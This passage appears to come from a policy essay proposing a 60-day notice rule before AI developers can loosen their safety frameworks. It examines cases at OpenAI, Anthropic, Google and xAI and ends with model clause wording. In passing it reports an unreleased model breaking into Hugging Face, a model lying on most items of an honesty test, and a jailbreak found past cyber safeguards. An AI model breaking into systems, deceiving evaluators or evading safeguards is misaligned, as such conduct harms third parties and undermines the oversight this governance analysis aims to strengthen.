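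OpenAI's claim about autonomy is also uncertain. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model in advance, saw it still making new findings after tens of hours of work, though that doesn't show it could run an attack unsupervised. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that it was, but it took the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

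Whichever reading is right, OpenAI published the narrower one and applied it the same day. If it had amended the framework that day under a 60-day notice period, the change would have taken effect on 6 April. Until then, OpenAI would have had to limit its own large-scale use of the model or improve its safeguards, though it might still have been able to sell the model to the public. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the framework, but none seems to have appeared in the ten months since.

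California's attorney general could have tested the two readings, but the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A similar complaint might be harder to bring now, because the SB 53 compliance document OpenAI published in May does not contain the disputed requirement.

Gallagher, who draws on the Midas Project's own research, describes two similar cases. Google had promised new tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an upgraded Deep Think that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said the Gemini 3 Pro tests still applied because Deep Think ran on that model, and later said it had run additional tests. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, and said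 the limit did not apply to a coding model.

A company can also dispute whether a model has reached a threshold. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" the model had met the framework's Critical definition for cybersecurity. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model meets one definition of Critical if it can attack hardened targets with novel strategies, given only a general goal. Reasonable people could disagree about whether one break-in proves that, but OpenAI makes the decision, and it is the company that would have to halt.

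These decisions rest with insiders at Anthropic too. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and proposes amendments with the chief executive. If a notice period covered only amendments, the same officer could avoid it by calling a change an interpretation.

### The case for exceptions

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how quickly a developer may need to act. OpenAI immediately paused much of the work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let individual projects resume under tighter controls. In August it also extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. A rule that made the company wait 60 days before taking any of these steps would have been dangerous.

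But all these measures made OpenAI's practice stricter, so a delay rule for loosenings would need no exception for them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards.

A developer could need to loosen a commitment urgently, though such cases are harder to imagine. For example, attackers might find a flaw in a monitoring program the framework requires, and the flaw might let them into the company's network. The developer would have to switch the program off at once, before a replacement was ready. Or a computer worm might start to spread through hospitals when the framework bars outsiders from using a model with exceptional hacking skills. Giving the hospitals' security teams access to the model that night might save lives.

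The argument from competition is less urgent but has some force. If a careless rival has already released a dangerous capability to everyone, a careful developer may reduce the risk very little by withholding it, while losing customers and influence. A rule with no exceptions can also encourage dishonesty, because a developer with no legitimate way to skip a wait has more reason to reinterpret the rule. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, said that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

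Competition justifies a quick exception less often than security does. A developer usually knows that a rival is close behind long before the rival's launch, so it can publish a conditional loosening in advance and let the notice period run. It may lose some sales if it waits a few more weeks, but any useful delay rule will sometimes cost a developer sales.

### Which remedies would work?

Outside confirmation would help most, because it takes the decision away from the company that wants the exception. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute are obvious candidates. Both tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release, and the UK institute needed only about ten hours of manual work to find a jailbreak that got past the model's cyber safeguards. Testers who examine several companies' models can compare safeguards better than a company that sees its rivals' products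 only from outside. They could probably answer a narrow question within days, such as whether a rival's safeguards are clearly weaker. But both institutes belong to governments that want their countries' AI companies to succeed, so they should have to publish their reasons.

A company could copy the Finnish threshold by requiring five sixths of its directors to agree that a change was urgent, but this would achieve little on most boards because they have no organised opposition. Requiring the consent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would be closer to the Finnish rule. Any risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors already needs the Trust's approval, and it must set out what Anthropic knows about those competitors' capabilities and safeguards.

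Automatic expiry is useful for emergencies that end. The monitoring program would be used again once engineers had fixed it, and the hospitals would lose access to the model after the worm had gone. Expiry helps much less once a developer has used the exception for a launch, because a launch is hard to undo. The Finnish border law shows that a temporary exception may also last much longer than planned. Extending an exception should require at least as much outside agreement as granting it did.

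Another option is to let the developer act first and have somebody ratify the decision later. US agencies do something similar when they issue a rule without notice and invite comments afterwards. The Government Accountability Office found that agencies had asked for comments on 77 of the 123 major rules in its sample that skipped the proposal stage, but never published a response for 26 of the 77. Later review therefore needs a default that works against the developer if nobody acts, such as restoring the old safeguard after 30 days unless an outsider has approved the change. It also needs a reviewer other than the board that declared the emergency, since the board is unlikely to admit a month later that there was no emergency.

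A narrower scope makes all of these easier. Belgium's temporary clause named the provisions it covered, and an emergency exception could similarly name the safeguard, the model and the users affected. It could then let a company give security teams at 50 hospitals access to a model without letting it sell the model to everyone. A competitor exception could shorten the wait instead of removing it, so that outsiders would still have time to check the claim about the rival.

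None of this would stop a developer from reinterpreting its rules. Courts read ambiguous insurance policies against the insurer that wrote them. A framework could adopt the same principle, so that the stricter reading applies until the company has published a clearer text and waited out the notice period. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have explained in February what it had meant, but it would have had to apply the safeguards for another 60 days. Developers would then have a reason to look for ambiguities before a launch. Someone outside the company would still have to settle disputes over whether a wording was ambiguous.

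## How should a notice rule for loosening AI commitments be written?

A workable rule could require a developer to follow both the old and new versions of its safety framework for 60 days after publishing a change. Stricter rules could then take effect at once and looser ones after 60 days, without anyone first having to classify changes that tighten some commitments and loosen others. Models already in training should stay under the old version for longer, because otherwise a developer can publish a change 60 days before a planned launch.

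### Who has proposed a comment period?

The clearest proposal came from a disagreement on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025. Anthropic had just narrowed its security standard, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a thread he had started the year before. He wrote that safety policies are not supposed to work by "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute".

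Another researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, was not sure. He thought that when nobody understands a risk well in advance, a company may learn more as the decision approaches and honestly conclude that a lower bar is enough. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a biased judgement, but he thought that was a reason to replace voluntary policies, not to treat them as already binding.

Greenblatt replied that much of the point of a published policy is that people can comment on it and press for a better one, which they can't do if it changes at the last minute. He favoured a norm against substantially weakening a policy "right as it is being applied". He accepted that a reasonable company might sometimes break this norm, but said it should then expect criticism, especially if it gave no good explanation. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic, and suggested that companies specify a period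 for public comments before a change takes effect. He thought even a short period might help. Neither proposed a length or said what a company should do with the comments.

Other proposals would limit loosening without requiring a waiting period. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argues that competing companies should never be free to abandon vital safeguards. Under this proposal, a regulator would define the risk levels and the action each one requires. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal regulator to set minimum standards and update them regularly. Under the group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety research improved, but could not reduce the public's safety margin.

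ARI's approach would protect the public better than a notice rule if the regulator set the minimum high enough. But a developer that had promised more than the minimum could apparently still drop the extra promises without warning. A notice rule would cover those, and a company could adopt one without waiting for Congress.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for legislators, would require less. Developers would have to describe their process for modifying their frameworks, but it could be as quick as they liked. They would also have to publish a safety report for any model with "materially weaker safeguards" than a comparable earlier one, but only when they released the model.

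### Who decides what counts as a loosening?

The simplest test for loosening is to compare the old and new texts and look for anything the new one allows for the first time or no longer requires.

A test for loosening based on the safeguards in use would miss important cases. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which concerned what it would do later, but as GovAI points out, it did not lower any existing safeguards. The problem with a test based on risk is that the company may be the one judging whether it has passed. Anthropic already sets itself the sensible aim of making a strong attempt, when it changes the safeguards described in a risk report, to ensure that lasting changes "do not significantly increase the level of risk", and it judges for itself whether it has done so. An authority with the power to block changes would need a test based on risk, but a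 notice rule can use a cruder one because it would only delay a harmless change.

Comparing the old and new texts still leaves some hard cases. In version 3.1, Anthropic ruled out a reading of its AI research threshold based on researchers' productivity, noting that doubling their productivity does not necessarily double progress. A model that only doubled productivity might therefore have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic considers the change a clarification of what it had always meant, but a sceptic could call it a loosening.

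The developer should not settle such questions alone, but sending every edit to an outside judge would delay useful changes. Few edits need a judge if the developer has to follow both the old and new versions during the waiting period. For 60 days after version 3.3, for example, a model would have counted as crossing the threshold for new biological weapons if it met either the old or the new definition. If a developer could not follow both versions, the older one would apply.

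This also deals with packages that tighten some rules and loosen others. The Swedish parliament had to accept or reject its package on abortion and citizenship as a whole, but a developer's stricter rules can start before its looser ones. The developer might object that it meant the two as a bargain. GovAI, for instance, describes the risk reports in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as compensation for the commitments Anthropic gave up. A developer that objects could give the stricter rules a later start date, since it was never obliged to adopt them.

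A notice rule doesn't help with a promise that was vague from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' documents, found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company gains no new freedom by deleting a sentence that says it may consider a pause. Ayobami's proposal would make changes easier to detect by replacing terms like "significant uplift" with examples of tasks a model can do at each risk level. Readers could then check whether an example had moved to a lower level.

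Some disputes would still need a referee, and Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve them before a model is released. The best candidates may be the outside evaluators who have started working inside Anthropic. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company committed to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's. They could see how a change would affect unreleased models, which readers of the published text can't. But the company let them in voluntarily, so it should not be able to remove them while they examine a proposed loosening.

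### How long should the wait be?

Readers need more time to review a rewrite than a short change. Greenblatt published his detailed critique nine days after Anthropic's May 2025 change, which was short and came with a redline. GovAI was still adding to its analysis 21 days after the release of version 3.0, which was a rewrite. Mowshowitz published his first long critique of it after 36 days, and after 37 days Anthropic made the two clarifications that readers had prompted.

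A 30-day wait would therefore end before some of the best criticism of a large rewrite appeared. Sixty days would leave roughly a month for reading and a month for the developer to answer. Ninety would give legislators and coalitions more time but would also force the developer to plan further ahead. For example, Anthropic published its change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4.

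| Wait | Narrower standard takes effect | Days after the actual launch | Last day to publish for a launch on 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 13 June 2025 | 22 | 22 April |
| 60 days | 13 July 2025 | 52 | 23 March |
| 90 days | 12 August 2025 | 82 | 21 February |

Anthropic could probably have met the 60-day deadline. *Activating ASL3 protections* says that when Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it acknowledged that its next models might need the stricter safeguards. That launch was on 24 February 2025, four weeks before the 60-day deadline and three days after the 90-day one. If Anthropic had narrowed the security standard in version 2.1 of its policy, published on 31 March, a 30-day wait would have ended in time for Opus 4, but a 60-day wait would have ended eight days late.

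Sixty days' notice seems a reasonable default, though no experiment supports that exact number. As with insiders' share-trading plans, the wait should also last until the public has had some time to examine the relevant results, which here are test results.

### What should the developer publish?

Greenblatt ended the critique by asking how many employees the new exclusion covered, what had prompted the change, and why Anthropic believed it had been complying with the old rule. Anthropic's announcement had left these questions open.

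The last of these is easy to overlook. Anthropic's policy required the stricter security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If the protections it had ready met only the narrower standard, the company might have been in breach before it changed the policy. Greenblatt also suggested innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true. A developer should therefore have to say whether it currently meets the rule it proposes to loosen, and which models in training or testing the change would affect. Naming those models could reveal product plans to rivals, so the developer could use code names.

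The developer should publish both a redline and a separate list of loosenings, because readers can miss changes if they have only one. In May 2025 a journalist reported in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company seemed to have dropped an early promise about defining its next safety level. The journalist later clarified that Anthropic's version page did not highlight the change, but a redline linked from that page discussed it. After a complete rewrite, when a redline is nearly unreadable, the developer could instead publish a table showing what happened to each old commitment.

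Each item on the list should come with a reason. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks it covers, along with a reference to cyber operations, without explaining why. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations but had not made them a formal category. It may have had good reasons for all three changes, but its long announcement focused on larger matters. A requirement to list each change with a reason would have obliged it to explain the smaller ones too.

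The waiting period for a loosening should not begin until the developer lists it. The developer would then have a reason to list doubtful changes instead of calling them minor.

### Which edits should restart the wait?

Anthropic released four more versions after version 3.0, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. If every edit had restarted a 60-day wait, the effective date of version 3.0 would have moved from 25 April 2026 to 1 June, 28 June, 25 July and finally 6 September. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December, so no later edit would have delayed it further. The table shows when version 3.0 would have taken effect under different restart rules.

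| What restarts the wait | 30-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit | 26 March | 6 September | 6 October |
| Only new loosenings, if version 3.1 was a clarification | 26 March | 25 April | 25 May |
| Only new loosenings, if version 3.1 was a loosening | 26 March | 6 September | 6 October |

Restarting a 60-day wait only for new loosenings brings the due date forward by more than four months, provided version 3.1 counts as a clarification. If it counts as a loosening, the due date moves to 1 June. Version 3.3, which loosened the biological threshold, arrives six days before 1 June and moves the due date to 25 July. Version 3.4 arrives before 25 July. One disagreement over the meaning of "progress" would have delayed the whole policy by 134 days.

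Giving each loosening its own 60-day notice period would be better. Most of version 3.0 would have taken effect on 25 April. The narrower reading of the AI research threshold would have followed on 1 June, the new biological threshold on 25 July, and the reduced staff access to risk reports on 6 September. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would have gained its right to request outside reviews on 29 April, the day Anthropic published that change. The dispute about version 3.1 would have affected only one threshold, for five weeks.

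Following both versions produces this result without a separate restart rule, as long as "both" covers the version in force when the period began and every version published during the past 60 days. A loosening then takes effect only after it has been in the published text for 60 days without a break. A developer could tighten its proposal in response to comments without restarting the wait, but it could not keep several loosenings ready, because only one version would be current and switching to a different loosening would start a new wait.

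These dates assume that Anthropic would have made the same edits on the same days. With a notice period, it would probably have combined some edits or fixed the unclear passages before publishing.

### Should pending launches stay under the old rule?

A notice period alone would not stop a developer that plans ahead. Under a 60-day wait, Anthropic would have had to publish its change by 23 March 2025, when Opus 4 was probably already in training. A rule that follows Greenblatt's norm would have to apply the old standard to any model already in training or testing when the developer publishes a loosening.

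Under this protection, a developer would usually have to wait one generation of models before using the looser standard, which at the current pace means months, not years. The protection should continue for some time after launch, perhaps six months, because a company could otherwise meet the old standard at launch and drop it immediately afterwards. A company could also claim that a lightly retrained model was new, so the rule should use the date when the company began training the underlying model.

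The notice rule should also allow an exception if the old rule turns out to be pointless or impossible to follow. Under a strict pending-launch rule, a developer that could not provide a required safeguard might have to discard a finished model. An independent reviewer could exempt the developer from the old rule by publishing a finding that the change would not materially increase the risk from that model. The developer would have to persuade the reviewer, who should not depend on the developer for business.

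### Who may respond, and must the developer answer?

Anyone should be able to comment, and staff should be able to do so anonymously. But few people are well qualified to criticise a framework, and most of those who are do it unpaid. Greenblatt wrote that he had kept some concerns about AI companies to himself because such criticism took so much time. Requiring companies to answer comments would give critics more reason to make the effort.

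The developer should have to answer each distinct objection, not each letter, or a campaign could overwhelm it with copies. It would not have to agree with any of the objections. If it had not published its answers two weeks before the change was due, the change would be delayed until it had. An independent reviewer with access to unredacted test results should publish an opinion within the first 30 days, so other people have time to use it.

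### What should happen after a breach?

The main remedy should be to keep the old commitment in force until the company gives proper notice, as the US pension rule suggests. The company would have to suspend any launch or internal use that depended on the change. A fine alone would deter little. Gallagher compares California's maximum fine with OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion, which was roughly 730,000 times as large.

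Anthropic has proposed stronger penalties to legislators, though not for enforcing a notice rule. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. One option would also let an agency stop a developer from deploying more models until it had corrected certain violations, such as failing to publish a required report. A legislature could add inadequate notice to those violations.

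Breaches of a notice rule would be easier to detect than most other breaches, because an auditor would mostly need to check dates and documents. About once a year, Anthropic already commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewer could compare the date of each loosening with the date the company first relied on it.

### Would the rule freeze mistakes?

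Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, argues that people should expect a new kind of risk policy to "change dramatically". In the discussion under his post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he compares it with other projects that ended up almost unrecognisable from their original pitches. A rule that slowed every correction could keep companies following procedures they knew to be bad.

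A 60-day wait usually does little harm. For example, when Anthropic doubled the interval between its tests in October 2024, a notice period would have forced it to complete at most one more round on the old schedule. The pending-launch rule could do more harm, so it needs an exception that the reviewer can grant. Correcting a mistake that left a rule too weak would require no wait.

GovAI says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to have commitments it will not follow. A notice rule is compatible with this, because a company could announce on the first day that it no longer believed in a commitment and explain why, while still following it for two more months.

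### Would a careful developer lose ground to its rivals?

A developer might have to hold back a finished model while its competitors kept releasing theirs. For a sense of scale, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the decision as a pause in general releases of new advanced models.

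Six weeks is ten days shorter than the 52 days, at most, that a 60-day wait would have delayed Opus 4. Anthropic, a leading developer, evidently thinks it can survive a six-week delay, but it chose the timing itself, and a smaller company might not be able to withstand the same delay. Except for pending launches, a developer could also avoid most of the loss by proposing loosenings before it needed them. A law covering all large developers would remove much of the remaining disadvantage.

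### Would developers promise less in the first place?

If promises become harder to withdraw, companies may make fewer of them or word them more vaguely. Anthropic's separate document for complying with California's law is some evidence for this. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the voluntary policy and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

A notice period should discourage companies from making promises less than a legal penalty would, because a company that regretted a promise could drop it after 60 days. But if the notice period were itself legally enforceable, companies might react to it as they would to a penalty. ARI's minimum standards would help, since a framework could not start out empty. A developer could also try out a stricter rule by giving it an end date. The rule would then expire without a notice period, and readers would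 know from the start how long it would last.

Promises that a company can drop overnight are worth less than they seem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, although people could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic in the discussion below it replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. With a 60-day notice period, the public would at least know that a promise would last that much longer. A few modest promises of that kind may be more useful than a long list that the company can drop without warning.

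### Model wording

A developer could put the following text in its framework, or a legislature could adapt it. Any emergency exception would need separate wording and confirmation from outside the company.

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| **1. Both versions apply.** We will follow the current version of this framework and every other version that was current at any time in the past 60 days. If they conflict, we will follow the oldest. Rules published with an end date expire on that date. | Stricter rules can start at once, while each looser one waits 60 days. Nobody has to classify a mixed package, and improving a proposal does not restart the wait. |
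| **2. Full notice.** With each new version we will publish a redline and a list of everything it newly allows or no longer requires. For each item we will give our reasons, the models affected, relevant test results and whether we now meet the old rule. The 60 days for an item begin when we list it, and end no sooner than 30 days after we publish the results. | Readers can see why the company wants a change and whether it is already in breach. The company gains nothing by leaving an item off the list or withholding results. |
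| **3. Pending launches.** If we began training a model before we listed a loosening, the old rule will cover that model until six months after its release. An independent reviewer may end this protection early by publishing a finding that the change would not materially increase the model's risk. | The company can't time a loosening to suit its next launch, but a pointless or impossible rule need not block a model for good. |
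| **4. Comments and answers.** Anyone may comment during the first 30 days, and an independent reviewer will publish an opinion in that time. No loosening will take effect until 14 days after we have answered each distinct objection in public. | Critics have a reason to do the work, and others have time to use the answers. |
| **5. Unclear wording.** If a rule has more than one reasonable reading, we will follow the strictest until we have clarified it under clauses 1 and 2. An independent reviewer will settle disputes. | The company can't avoid the wait by reinterpreting a rule. |
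| **6. Breach.** A loosening has no effect until we have met these conditions. We will suspend any launch or internal use that relied on it too early. An outside auditor will check our compliance each year. | The company can't pay a fine and keep the benefit of breaking the rule. |
| **7. Scope.** These clauses cover every document in which we promise safeguards against catastrophic risk. They also cover any change to these clauses. | The company can't move its promises to an unprotected document or delete the notice period overnight. |
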